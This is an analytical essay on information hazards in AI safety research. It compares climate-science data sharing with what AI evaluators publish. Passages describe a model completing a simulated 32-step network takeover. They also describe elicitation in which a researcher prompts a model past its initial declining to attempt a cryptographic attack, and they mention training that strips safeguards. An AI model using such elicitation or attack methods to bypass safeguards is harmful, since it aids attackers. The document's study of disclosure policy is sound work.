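# Information hazards as a limit on open international coordination of AI safety research

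## What an information hazard is, and the argument that it limits coordination

An information hazard is a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The design of a weapon is the textbook example. AI safety research, which studies how advanced AI systems could do damage and how to prevent it, also produces information hazards, because a finding that helps one country defend itself may also help an attacker or a rival government. Climate scientists built a coordinated global field largely by sharing data, models and results openly, but information hazards are one reason to doubt that AI safety researchers can do the same.

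In April 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute tested how far Claude Mythos Preview, a new AI model from the American company Anthropic, could carry a cyberattack. According to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises that no model could complete before April 2025. The institute had also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and estimated that people would need 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts and was the first model to do so. The network had no active defenders, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

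Staff who hold such a result have to decide how much of it to share abroad, and with whom. They could share only the score, add the prompts, tools and computing budget that produced it, or hand over the full log of a successful run. Each addition helps foreign defenders, but also helps anyone who wants to use a similar model to attack a real network. Staff could share the result with one close ally's testing team, every friendly government that has such a team, or the public. In its post, the institute published the scores, the computing budget and the limits of the test, with some advice on basic security. It did not include a step-by-step record of the attacks there or mention whether other governments learned more in private.

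Agencies elsewhere in Europe had little information about the model, and Anthropic, not the institute, decided who could use it. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that Politico asked eight national cybersecurity agencies about the model, and only Germany's confirmed that it was in talks with the company. Even the German agency had not been able to test the model. Gizmodo's *European Cyber Agencies Feel Left Out of Anthropic’s Spooky AI Party* quotes a spokesperson for the Dutch agency from the same survey, who said that the impact of the vulnerabilities was hard to verify "without technical details". Those details would also interest an attacker.

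### Bostrom's definition and types

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that comes from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could "cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The definition excludes false information, even when it is damaging, but covers true information that nobody has released yet, such as a log on an institute's server that could cause harm if it spread. Hazardous information doesn't necessarily have to stay secret. Bostrom thinks that in many cases it is best to do nothing about the hazard, because the benefits of information can far outweigh its harms.

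Bostrom sorts hazards partly by the form in which the information is transmitted, and five of those forms matter here. The simplest is the data hazard, in which specific details are dangerous, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear bomb. In an idea hazard, a general idea is dangerous even without such details. The idea that a fission reaction could make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, and once one country has built a bomb, everyone else knows that it can be done.

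An attention hazard can arise even when the information is already public. Someone who wants to do harm faces a vast number of possible methods, and pointing to a potent one shortens the search. Nonlinear, an incubator for projects meant to protect the long-term future, gives the example of poisoned Tylenol capsules in its reading notes on the subject. Poisoning the painkiller had long been feasible, but a run of cases began only once the idea got publicity. Trying to suppress information can also draw attention to it. Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, which Bostrom calls a rather dull book, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

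A template hazard comes from spreading a way of doing things that others can imitate, as when a firm copies a competitor's working processes or a child picks up the habits of a bad role model. A signalling hazard comes from what a communication reveals about the person who makes it. In Bostrom's example, serious researchers avoid a topic that attracts crackpots because working on it might make them look like crackpots too, so an important topic may go unstudied.

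The British test could involve any of these. The log of a successful run is data, while the mere fact that a model can take over a network from start to finish is closer to an idea. A warning about one kind of weak system draws attention to such systems. The test itself may be a template. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) points out that a measure of a dangerous ability can guide someone trying to build a system that has it. An institute that suddenly refuses to discuss a model may signal that it has found something.

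Whether information is hazardous also depends on whose interests are considered. A tip to the police is a hazard to the criminal but good for nearly everyone else. Bostrom calls information an enemy hazard when it strengthens an adversary, and a competitiveness hazard when it strengthens a competitor, even one that means no harm. Such differences are hard to avoid between states, since two governments may agree on every fact about a finding and still disagree about whether it is hazardous for the other to have it.

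### Secrets, classification and dual use

Whether information is a hazard depends on what people could do with it, regardless of who already has it. An old budget memo may stay classified for decades after its project has closed, even though its release would endanger nobody. The genomes of Ebola, Marburg, smallpox and the 1918 influenza virus are hazards, yet Bostrom noted in 2011 that all four were in the public domain. He also noted that machines that synthesise DNA were becoming better and easier to obtain.

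A trade secret is information that a firm keeps to itself because exclusive possession is worth money. Its loss hurts the owner, so Bostrom counts it as an "intellectual property hazard", though it may not hurt anyone else. When a government classifies information, it legally restricts access to people with security clearance and a need to know. The official reason is that the information is dangerous, but governments sometimes have other reasons too. Bostrom quotes an essay by Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that access to deeper secrets brings status in a culture of secrecy, so insiders come to see publication itself as a threat to national security.

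Dual-use research is research whose results can be used both to protect and to harm. The label applies to the work as a whole, though much of it may be safe to publish. Biologists have a narrower category, "dual-use research of concern". The definition Nonlinear reproduces covers life-sciences research that can reasonably be expected to produce knowledge or products that could be directly misused, with broad consequences for public health and safety. Bostrom's concept of an information hazard is broader than either because it includes many hazards that don't come from research, such as a burglar knowing when a family will be home.

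A single AI finding can fit all of these descriptions. One example is a new method of elicitation, which is testers' use of prompting, tools or further training to bring out the most a model can do. The company that devised the method may treat it as a trade secret, a government may classify it, and both defenders and attackers may find it useful. A non-disclosure agreement might address the company's concern but not the government's.

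### What researchers share, and through whom

Much of the exchange between governments goes through AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. Britain's replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025. Institutes and offices from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The network's *Mission Statement* (2024) describes its members as technical organisations that help governments and society understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest ways to reduce them. The network, which does not include China, has since become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts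 to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the change in December 2025.

Bucknall and colleagues distinguish two ways such bodies work together. Coordination means that several parties acknowledge shared views or agree on common goals, and pursue those goals independently and in parallel. Collaboration means that they do the work jointly. An example of coordination is the statement of shared intent on AI that ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed at Seoul in 2024. The British and American institutes collaborated when they ran a safety test together. A declaration of intent doesn't require anyone to reveal a finding. Coordination modelled on climate research requires more openness, because research groups working in parallel have to be able to use one another's output.

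A research programme of that sort has a good deal to share:

- Agendas: which questions to study, and in what order. Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on working together on AI safety in June 2026, according to the AI Security Institute.
- Methods, such as how to set up a test and score it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a public guide of this kind.
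- Data, including the questions in a test and the records of how models answered them.
- Models. A developer can let outsiders query a model, or can hand over its weights, the numbers learned in training; whoever holds a copy of those can run and alter the model.
- Results, from a headline score down to the individual failures behind it. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes a joint exercise on how well models follow safety rules in different languages.
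- Joint assessments, in which experts from many countries survey the evidence. Britain coordinated 30 countries on the first international scientific report on advanced AI, as the AI Security Institute's *Our fourth progress report* records.

### The argument

The argument that information hazards limit coordination has five premises:

1. Climate coordination depended on open sharing.
2. Much of what AI safety researchers would need to share is hazardous.
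3. Nobody can remove the hazardous part without losing what colleagues need.
4. States will not share sensitive findings or models, even with allies.
5. Restricted sharing cannot do the work of open sharing.

Therefore, coordination on the climate model can cover only the harmless part of AI safety research.

The claim about climate science is that groups in different countries coordinated through openness, working in parallel because each could see, check and reuse what the others produced.

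To show that AI safety research can be hazardous, a defender of the argument can cite Bucknall and colleagues, who identify four risks in cooperating with a rival. First, safety research may advance AI in general, because some safety techniques also make models perform better. This side effect is usually called a capability externality, and one example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. Second, the benefit may go mainly to the rival, which matters most to a state that believes it is ahead. Third, some projects would expose sensitive facts about something other than AI. For example, researchers may need detailed knowledge of a country's digital infrastructure to estimate what an AI cyberattack could do to it. Fourth, a malicious partner could plant a backdoor in shared software. This risk comes more from working together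 than from the spread of information, but it gives a government the same reason to hold back.

According to the third premise, cutting the dangerous parts from a finding also removes what makes it useful to a colleague, because the same information makes it useful to an attacker. Bostrom made a similar point about defence in general, that the better defenders focus on their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions may be to an adversary. On this view, the Dutch agency could not have checked any version of the finding that was safe to send, so its complaint reflects a general problem rather than one company's access policy.

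The premise about states predicts how governments will behave, and its defenders can point to events in June 2026. That month the American government ordered Anthropic, with little warning, to suspend foreign access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fortune (2026). Customers in allied countries lost access too. The restrictions ended on June 30, but Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations, according to Techzine. The EU's cybersecurity agency later obtained access to Mythos 5, but neither it nor the British institute received the newer Mythos 5.1, Techzine reported, citing an insider for the British case. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes how decisions about who may use such models are moving out of open politics and into national security. These events concern access to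 models, and the premise predicts that governments will treat findings about models the same way.

As a compromise, governments could share with a vetted group what they will not make public. The last premise is that such channels can exist but cannot replace openness. A vetted group can check its own work, but Nonlinear's notes list several drawbacks of secrecy that bear on this premise: experts outside the group cannot point out flaws, researchers in separate compartments lose sight of the overall goal, and talented people stay away from a field that looks empty from outside.

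If the useful findings are hazardous and nobody can make them safe to publish, that alone limits open coordination to harmless findings. The premises about states and restricted sharing are meant to rule out vetted exchange as a substitute, and either would be enough. Vetted exchange fails if governments refuse to take part, and it also fails if they take part but achieve less than openness did. Anyone who hopes to get climate-style results through restricted channels therefore has to answer both premises. The word "much" in the second premise is also vague, and the conclusion doesn't specify how large the harmless part of the field is, so a reader could accept all five premises and still expect a large open programme if that part is large.

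## How far climate science relied on open data

Climate scientists coordinated through open data, but they openly shared only an agreed core. Weather services put commercial conditions on some observations, and navies and intelligence agencies kept others secret for decades. Restricted data contributed too, since some of the evidence that Arctic sea ice was thinning came from submarine readings that the US Navy had once kept secret. Climate coordination therefore depended on open sharing of the core data, but that doesn't show the subject was harmless.

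### The World Data Centers

Organised worldwide data exchange took shape in the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, when 67 countries measured the Earth's physical environment to a common plan. The planners created the World Data Centers to make the observations readily available to scientists in all countries, according to the World Data Center for Geomagnetism, Kyoto. The International Council for Science's *World Data Center System* describes a series of guides, first issued in 1957, that specified the data for each discipline. National committees ran the centres under common rules and at their own countries' expense.

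Korsmo (2010), in *The Origins and Principles of the World Data Center System*, used archives to show that the system's designers intended full and open access to data, while respecting individual investigators' right to publish their results. The centres were in the United States, the Soviet Union, Europe and Asia, and kept multiple copies so that no single catastrophe could destroy the data.

The data came from thirteen disciplines, from oceanography to cosmic rays, all of which had direct military implications, according to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science. American strategists expected the results to help with nuclear submarines and intercontinental missiles. *A benchmark for the environment* (Goossen, 2020) traces the request for worldwide help to these strategists, who wanted comprehensive knowledge of the planet for security reasons and needed researchers everywhere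 to get it.

Soviet scientists had their own reasons to be careful. At a 1949 meeting chaired by Stalin, the Politburo discussed fears that information about uranium reserves was leaving the country. *Aspects of the Soviet IGY* (Bulkeley, 2008) reports that at least four geologists died under interrogation or in the camps in the purge that followed. The Soviet Academy of Sciences did not agree to join the International Geophysical Year (IGY) until March 1954, a year after Stalin's death and 18 months after its first invitation.

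The planners separated "basic data" from "final products" so that enemies could exchange data. Basic data were single readings, which a country could give to an enemy because they supposedly had no value without context. Final products, such as reports, could stay classified. The distinction was weak, since anyone who collects enough readings can write the report, but scientists could use it to argue to their governments for sharing data.

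Once the exchange began, both sides counted the data they sent and received, and the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science describes data as a kind of currency between them. The geophysicists who ran the Soviet centre often told their patrons that the Soviet Union was getting the better deal. The system worked less smoothly than its rules implied. Bulkeley found that the Soviet centre was not yet running at the end of 1957 and that researchers did not use most of the programme's data at the time.

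### Essential data and data with conditions

By the 1990s the main threat to free exchange was commercial. Weather services had begun to sell forecasts, and some worried that foreign competitors would resell data the services had given away. In 1995 the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather, climate and water, responded with a compromise, *Resolution 40 (Cg-XII)*. Under it, members "shall" provide essential data free of charge and without discrimination, and "should" provide additional data, but may place conditions on it.

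The essential tier was a minimum that included six-hourly readings from surface stations, reports from ships, buoys and aircraft, severe weather warnings, and enough other data to describe the atmosphere at a scale of about 200 kilometres. For additional data, a member could restrict re-export for commercial purposes, and the service that supplied the data could withhold them from a recipient that broke the conditions. Researchers and teachers were to have free access to both tiers for non-commercial work, so on paper the commercial limits hardly affected climate science.

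Resolution 40 also gave weather services a working test for when results derived from restricted data were safe to pass on. A service could distribute the output of a global forecasting model regardless of the conditions on its input data. But a product that relied heavily on additional data was supposed to carry the original conditions if someone could easily recover those data from it.

In 2021 WMO's members replaced Resolution 40 with a single policy for weather, climate, oceans, ice and several other fields. The new policy kept the two tiers and renamed them "core" and "recommended" (WMO, 2021). The core climate data include the long series of measurements that researchers need to understand climate change, and members must make them available promptly, with a tentative maximum delay of one year. Members may still attach conditions to recommended data, but they should give public research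 and education bodies free access for non-commercial purposes.

Both policies leave governments considerable freedom. The 2021 text recognises their right to decide how and to what extent they make data available, while warning that "without reciprocity, international data exchange cannot be sustained". WMO (2023) explains that, in principle, the policy creates no new duties by itself. The specific obligations are in WMO's technical regulations, which its members can change.

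### One model comparison, step by step

The World Climate Research Programme, which WMO and the International Council of Scientific Unions founded in 1980, coordinates research that builds on these observations. In 1995 it began the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, in which groups in many countries run the same experiments on their own climate models. "Coupled" means that a model simulates the atmosphere and the oceans together. In one standard experiment, each group simulates the climate from 1850 to the recent past:

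1. The organisers publish a protocol, which fixes the period, the quantities to record and the format of the files. If the groups could not see a common protocol, nobody could tell whether two models disagreed about the climate or had just run different experiments.
2. Every group uses the same forcings, which are outside influences on the climate such as greenhouse gases, volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun's output. The groups take these from shared files. A group without access would have to make its own estimates, and a difference in the assumed eruptions could then pass for a difference between the models.
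3. Each group runs its model and puts the output in a public archive, held on linked servers in several countries. Without the archive, researchers would have to ask every group for its results, and a group whose model had done badly could refuse.
4. Researchers who did not build the models compare the output with observations. In 2007, for example, a team led from the US National Snow and Ice Data Center found that Arctic summer ice was shrinking faster than almost any of the models had simulated. If outsiders could not see the output, each group would mostly check its own work, and an error common to all the models would be harder to notice.

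A closed group of modelling teams could complete the first two steps by agreeing on a protocol and sharing files among themselves. The last two steps need openness much more, because their value comes from people the group would not have thought to invite.

Even so, the groups don't share everything. The project collects the models' output but does not require anyone to release the models' code, some of which is available only under licence. In the project's fifth round, some groups also limited their output to non-commercial use. Coordination needed comparable results that outsiders could examine, and the groups could supply those without releasing their code.

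### How the Navy's ice measurements came out

American submarines have measured Arctic sea ice from below since 1958, using upward-pointing sonar. The Navy needed the information for navigation and defence and classified it as secret. In January 1998, the US National Science Foundation announced the release of the first of about 20 cruise tracks, from April 1992, in *Newly Declassified Submarine Data Will Help Study of Arctic Ice*. The Arctic Submarine Laboratory had approved the release on behalf of the Chief of Naval Operations, but only for data from a swath of ocean roughly between Alaska and the North Pole. People called this area the "Gore Box", after Vice President Al Gore, who had pressed for declassification.

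*Thinning of the Arctic sea-ice cover* (Rothrock, Yu and Maykut, 1999) compared ice draft measured on submarine cruises in 1993–1997 with draft measured in 1958–1976. Draft is the part of the ice below the waterline, about nine tenths of its thickness. The comparison used 29 places where the old and new tracks crossed or ran close together, and included only summer and autumn cruises from the earlier period. Mean draft at the end of the melt season had fallen from 3.1 metres to 1.8 metres. According to NASA's *Climate Clues in the Ice*, Drew Rothrock had expected a loss of perhaps half a metre, and he cautioned that the measurements alone could not show how much of the change was natural.

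As the Navy released more data, researchers could check the result. Rothrock, Percival and Wensnahan (2008), in *The decline in arctic sea-ice thickness*, analysed 34 cruises from 1975 to 2000, left out the older readings digitised by hand, and used a statistical model to separate the long-term change from differences between seasons and places. They found that mean draft fell from 3.42 metres in 1980 to 2.29 metres in 2000. This confirmed the thinning, but after correcting for a bias in the sonar, they put the decline over this period at 36%, against 43% in the 1999 paper.

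The limits on release also made it harder to explain the missing ice. Some of the ice missing from the release area might have drifted into Russian waters or towards Canada and Greenland, and Rothrock and his co-authors wrote that they could not settle this clearly without more data from outside the area. Some earlier researchers had published maps based on classified readings from outside the area. The Navy declassified the maps, but the readings stayed out of the public archive, so other scientists could not fully check the maps.

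Release remained slow. According to a 2018 note on the Polar Science Center's *US Submarines* page, some data from a 2014 cruise were still awaiting declassification, so the researchers had used a coarser version of the measurements.

### MEDEA and the Arctic atlases

The release of the submarine data was part of a larger effort to get environmental information out of American military and intelligence archives. In 1992 the CIA set up a task force of about 70 environmental scientists, later renamed MEDEA, and gave them high-level security clearances. They could examine spy-satellite images and naval measurements, judge what would be useful to science, and press for its release. The fullest account is Baker and Zall's *The MEDEA Program*. Both helped to run the programme and Zall was a CIA officer, so their praise for it should be discounted somewhat, but much of what the programme released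 is in public archives.

In February 1995 President Clinton ordered the release, almost in full, of images from the earliest spy satellites. These pictures, more than 800,000 of them, added 12 years of coverage to a civilian record that began in 1972. The agencies reduced images from newer satellites to a resolution of one metre before releasing them. MEDEA supported the development of technology to prevent anyone from restoring the original detail, which would have revealed how good the cameras were.

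The scientists also asked for images that the intelligence agencies had no reason of their own to take. Walter Munk told Zall that images of military targets were of little use to an oceanographer. The agencies agreed to take about 1,800 new images of "non-traditional targets", such as glaciers, forests and sea ice. They later agreed to return to some 500 fixed sites around the world. At first only the cleared scientists could see the new images. The National Academies describe the images from the fixed sites as held "in trust" in classified archives, with the goal of releasing them later.

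When data was closed, other scientists sometimes had to work without it. In the early 1990s Marcia McNutt led the scientific work on a voyage between Easter Island and New Zealand. On parts of the route, the only earlier ship tracks were Captain Cook's. The Navy already had satellite measurements showing the shape of the seabed there, but had not released them all. McNutt told Baker that the expedition had been "hunting in the dark". After MEDEA asked for the rest of the measurements, the Navy declassified them, and they became the basis for the first detailed digital map of the world's ocean floor.

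MEDEA also worked with Russia, a former enemy. During the Cold War the Russian Arctic was closed to Western scientists, and Russian databases held 85% of all observations of the Arctic Ocean. Under a commission led by Gore and the Russian prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, the two countries produced joint atlases of the ocean. Russia contributed more than 1.4 million winter observations, which staff transcribed from 900,000 pages of documents in St Petersburg. Together with newly declassified US Navy data, these observations more than doubled the data available to American scientists. Researchers later used the Russian records to show that most of the Arctic Ocean had become much saltier from 1976.

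This exchange depended heavily on politics. Before the commission existed, Russian security agents at Murmansk airport had confiscated a laptop full of ocean data from the American scientist Sydney Levitus, who got it back only after Gore raised the matter with Chernomyrdin. Baker and Zall call the opening with Russia a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity. MEDEA lost its funding around 2001, started again in 2008 and closed in 2015, as the CIA confirmed to Defense One (*CIA Ends Its Climate Research Program*, 2015). The intelligence agencies have kept some of their climate work secret. As of June 2025, the National Security Archive (2025) was still calling for the release of a 2008 assessment of climate change.

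MEDEA is evidence that restricted sharing can be useful, because a small group of scientists with security clearances identified valuable data and got much of it published. It is weaker evidence that such a group can replace an open field, because most of the results that made the programme worthwhile came after the data was released and scientists without clearances could use it too.

### Why openness was cheap

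Weather crosses borders, so global forecasting models need continuous observations from every region, which no country can collect alone. Even during the International Geophysical Year, the United States ran only 558 of the 2,456 stations, by Bulkeley's count, and no country ran more. Weather services that shared their readings received forecasts they could not have made by themselves.

AI safety researchers need one another less than climate scientists do. A model behaves much the same wherever it is tested, so an institute with good staff and access to the model can learn a lot without foreign help. But it may lack that access, as the German cybersecurity agency did with Mythos Preview. Governments can offer one another tests in their own languages and knowledge of their own infrastructure. Still, a country with no leading AI company has less to trade than even a small country has in weather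 data, where observations from every territory improve global coverage.

Temperature records have no military use, which is the other common explanation for climate science's openness, but ice thickness and the shape of the seabed matter to submarines. Governments made such data safe enough to share by releasing it only for some areas, blurring images or delaying its release. AI institutes could similarly publish findings on only some risks, release scores without the prompts and logs behind them, or withhold a result until someone has fixed the flaw it reveals.

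Blurring data before sharing it is likely to work less well for AI than for climate science. Researchers can still see where a glacier ends in a one-metre image, but a foreign institute can't learn from a score alone how an attack worked or whether the testers brought out the most the model could do. The rule from the International Geophysical Year, under which planners could share single readings and let governments classify the reports, would also have to be reversed. In a test of hacking ability, the summary is usually the safer part to share, and the record of a single successful attack may be the most dangerous.

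Waiting for secret data to be released did climate scientists relatively little harm. Robert Bindschadler, a NASA scientist who belonged to MEDEA, told New Security Beat that intelligence data are most useful to the agencies immediately, while much scientific data become more valuable over time. A submarine's route from 1960 hardly matters to an enemy decades later, but its ice measurements are a baseline that nobody can collect again. AI findings lose value to defenders much faster, because developers keep replacing their models. A delay of a few weeks while a company repairs a flaw may be reasonable, but after ten years the finding would be of little use.

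Money was also a smaller obstacle to sharing climate data than it is to sharing AI safety research. WMO describes the cost of free data as the revenue that weather services could have earned by selling it, and cites economic analyses that found the benefits far larger. Public bodies held most of the data, so governments could decide among themselves whether to charge for it. In AI, private companies hold the most capable models and many of the findings about them, and they could lose much more by sharing these than weather services lose by giving away data.

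The model comparison carries over best to AI safety, because climate groups never had to hand over their models. AI institutes could publish a common protocol, run it separately on whatever models they can reach, and compare the results. The joint exercise on safety rules in different languages, which the Australian government described in 2025, is a step in that direction. Test questions are harder to publish than data on volcanic eruptions, because public questions can end up in a model's training data, and a high score may then show only that the model has seen the answers. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can help with serious harm, the model's answers may also be hazardous. An AI version of the project would then have to close its archive, and outsiders could no longer use it to find the modellers' mistakes.

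## Which AI safety findings are dangerous to publish

Researchers can safely publish most of a dangerous-capability evaluation, so an AI version of the climate archive could stay partly open. The main dangers are in the test tasks, the elicitation method and the model's raw outputs, which researchers already edit or withhold. Editing works fairly well for the tasks but badly for the elicitation method, because colleagues who don't know how the testers drew out a model's abilities can't tell whether a low score reflects the model's limits or inadequate testing.

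### What each layer of an evaluation gives away

Suppose an institute tests whether a model could help someone with little training to make a biological weapon. Its staff first describe who the attacker is, what resources they have and which step would probably defeat them. A colleague abroad can use this description of the threat to judge whether the test fits it and to look for dangers the test misses. An attacker might learn which route experts fear most, which is an attention hazard, but a description in general terms gives away little. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), for example, warns that AI agents working with biological software may have abilities that testers would miss if they examined either one alone. The forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Testers who read the warning have a reason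 to examine the two together, but an attacker doesn't learn which software to use.

Foreign governments can learn from the headline result, usually a score, that a danger has arrived and start to prepare, but attackers can also learn that the model is worth trying. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, adds that leaked results could guide malicious or competing groups towards research they had not thought promising. A score reveals most when the developer has not released the model, because attackers can try a public model themselves.

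The scoring method covers how testers mark answers, who wrote the answer key and how often the graders agreed. Other researchers need these details to compare results. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting such tests (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), notes that a model's multiple-choice results may correlate poorly with its results on open-ended questions. An attacker gains almost nothing from knowing the marking procedure. The answer key is more sensitive because the answer to an open-ended question about laboratory work may explain how to do that work correctly.

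Publishing the tasks used to test models for dangerous capabilities lets other researchers repeat the test on other models and find badly written questions. It also gives attackers a list of problems that experts regard as obstacles. A simple knowledge question may reveal no more than a textbook does, but a long, realistic task may amount to an outline of the attack.

Elicitation is the hardest layer to divide, and Anthropic's work on cryptography shows how much it can matter. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company asked Claude Mythos Preview to improve the best attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption method. The model at first declined to try, on the grounds that improvement was impossible. A researcher replied that models tend to think this and need a lot of prompting, and later sent a few more messages asking for something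 hard and new. After about three days, the model found the central idea of an attack at least 200 times faster than the previous best. Testers who accepted the first refusal would have reported that the model could not do this.

A foreign institute needs to know about elicitation methods to interpret someone else's result or to test its own country's models properly. But Thurnherr warns that the same methods could help people misuse existing or future models. The risk depends on the method. Anthropic published its prompts verbatim, but an attacker could have thought of most of them. A training procedure that removes a model's safeguards and sharpens its knowledge of pathogens would be much more dangerous to publish.

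Raw outputs are the model's full answers or the log of everything it did. A colleague can use them to check that a success was real and that the grader did not make a mistake. Records of failures also show where the model got stuck and how close it came to succeeding. However, an attacker may be able to copy a working attack directly from the record of a success.

Some layers of a finding help colleagues much more than they help attackers. Scoring methods, for example, are valuable to colleagues and nearly useless to attackers, while the log of a successful attack is useful to both. The argument's third premise, that nobody can remove the hazard without losing what colleagues need, therefore applies mainly to elicitation and records of successful runs.

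### What researchers already hold back

In 2024 the leading developers kept many of their tests for hazardous knowledge private, which left outside researchers little to work with. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) responded in *The WMDP Benchmark* (short for "Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy") with a public set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, which cost more than $200,000 to develop. The questions avoid the most dangerous knowledge and cover knowledge that leads up to it, is closely related to it or forms part of it, so a model that fails them probably lacks the dangerous knowledge too.

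The team filtered the questions in several stages. Experts flagged any question they considered sensitive, and the team dropped it immediately. Most of the concern was about biology and chemistry, so two more experts checked every question in those subjects. The team also worked with outside lawyers to assess the set against American export controls. It left out some areas of biology from the start because it thought even listing them in public was unwise.

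The team kept the 122 sensitive biology questions it had removed as a private test, so it could check whether filtering had made the public set less useful. It applied unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge, to two models. The smaller model's accuracy on the public biology questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing would give 25%. Both models did about as well on the private questions as on the public ones, before and after unlearning. Outsiders could therefore use the filtered questions to measure and remove this knowledge almost as well as with the full set. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) still used the filtered set to test a new unlearning method.

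This is good evidence against the third premise, but only for one kind of test. The comparison involved two models, both small by current standards. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, a high score doesn't show that a model is dangerous, because the model may still be unable to combine what it knows into the steps of an attack. McCaslin and colleagues cite a finding that models' scores on the biology questions levelled off well below 100%, probably because the answer key contains errors. Testers need longer and more realistic tasks to judge the strongest models, and such tasks are harder to make safe by filtering.

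Developers still keep many of their own biology tests private. STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, lists 28 criteria for public reports on tests of chemical and biological knowledge. They drew up the list after consulting 23 experts from government, companies and elsewhere. A developer may leave out hazardous details, such as how to acquire a weapon or complete a critical part of an attack. To get credit for a criterion despite the omission, it has to give the details to an independent party, such as an AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that party.

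One of STREAM's model answers shows how much a report can redact. It gives an invented question about modifying a pathogen, with the pathogen and the trait blacked out, and a sample answer with about 600 words of procedure removed. Readers learn that the task was long, technical and of roughly average difficulty for the test, but they could not repeat it.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from March 2025, sorts the same kinds of information by audience. Some of it is for the public, some for trusted networks of governments, researchers and other developers, and some only for the few people responsible for dealing with the risk. The two schemes treat the layers of a biological test as follows:

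| Layer | What STREAM asks developers to publish | Who should see it, according to the Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Threat studied | The type of attacker, the means of misuse and the AI abilities of concern | The public for the general question; trusted networks for the full threat model |
| Headline result | Average or best scores, their uncertainty and the overall conclusion | The public, unless the result exposes a weakness that attackers could exploit |
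| Scoring method | The answer format, the source of the answer key and how well graders agreed | The public, except for details that point to misuse |
| Test tasks | At least one example, with redactions if necessary | The public for a safe example; developers, evaluators and security agencies for private test sets |
| Elicitation method | A detailed description, with sensitive parts going to an independent party | Trusted networks |
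| Raw outputs | A sample answer, with redactions if necessary | No general rule; outputs that expose a specific vulnerability stay private |

The schemes differ most on elicitation. Many of the experts the Frontier Model Forum consulted wanted developers to disclose their elicitation methods publicly, but there was not enough agreement, so the forum put them in the middle tier. That tier explicitly covers proprietary methods as well as sensitive ones. Companies also have commercial reasons to withhold these methods, so an outsider can't easily tell whether a developer left something out for safety or for business. STREAM's independent statement is meant to address this problem. It can assure a foreign institute that the developer tested the model properly, but the institute still can't build on a method it hasn't seen.

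The forum also lets the level of disclosure depend on the result. Some experts want more openness when a developer says that a model lacks a dangerous ability, so that outsiders can check. If the model turns out to have the ability, researchers may publish little beyond the overall level of risk. This is sensible for each individual report, but it gives foreign colleagues the most detail about the least worrying models. Silence also becomes a signalling hazard, because it suggests that the model has the ability. An institute could avoid this by deciding before the test which layers it will publish, though it would then have to hold back some harmless results.

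The more detailed exchange now takes place out of public view. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers already share many details with outside bodies such as AI safety institutes. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* describes an agreement, signed by its member firms in March 2025, under which they exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous abilities. They may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes. The forum says the agreement led to concrete improvements at member firms in its first year, but doesn't describe any. It is still exploring how to share with governments.

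### How the danger differs between fields

In biology, a published method can remain dangerous for decades, and there may be no defence to prepare. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, give the example of viruses that are very hard to vaccinate against, such as HIV. If nobody can make a vaccine, publication loses its main benefit to defenders. Biologists have fought over publication for such reasons, most famously over experiments on the H5N1 flu virus. The Frontier Model Forum promises on its *AI-Bio Workstream* page to publish material only after experts have reviewed it.

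Publishing flaws has traditionally been safer in cybersecurity than in fields where problems are harder to fix, because programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks and automatic updates then spread the repair. Defenders also need much of the same knowledge as attackers. Li and colleagues warned that removing cybersecurity knowledge from a model might harm defenders as much as attackers, and suggested that approved professionals could use the unrestricted version.

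That comparison assumes defenders can keep up with repairs. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that language models were finding so many bugs that the people who check and fix them were struggling to cope. As the backlog grows, each published flaw stays useful to attackers for longer. Cybersecurity researchers can still publish a flaw once someone has fixed it, but they may have to wait longer.

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, and interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a model. Neither usually produces anything that helps someone carry out an attack. The usual worry is a capability externality, meaning that safety research also makes AI more capable. Thurnherr points out that the techniques that make AI systems safer also make them more reliable.

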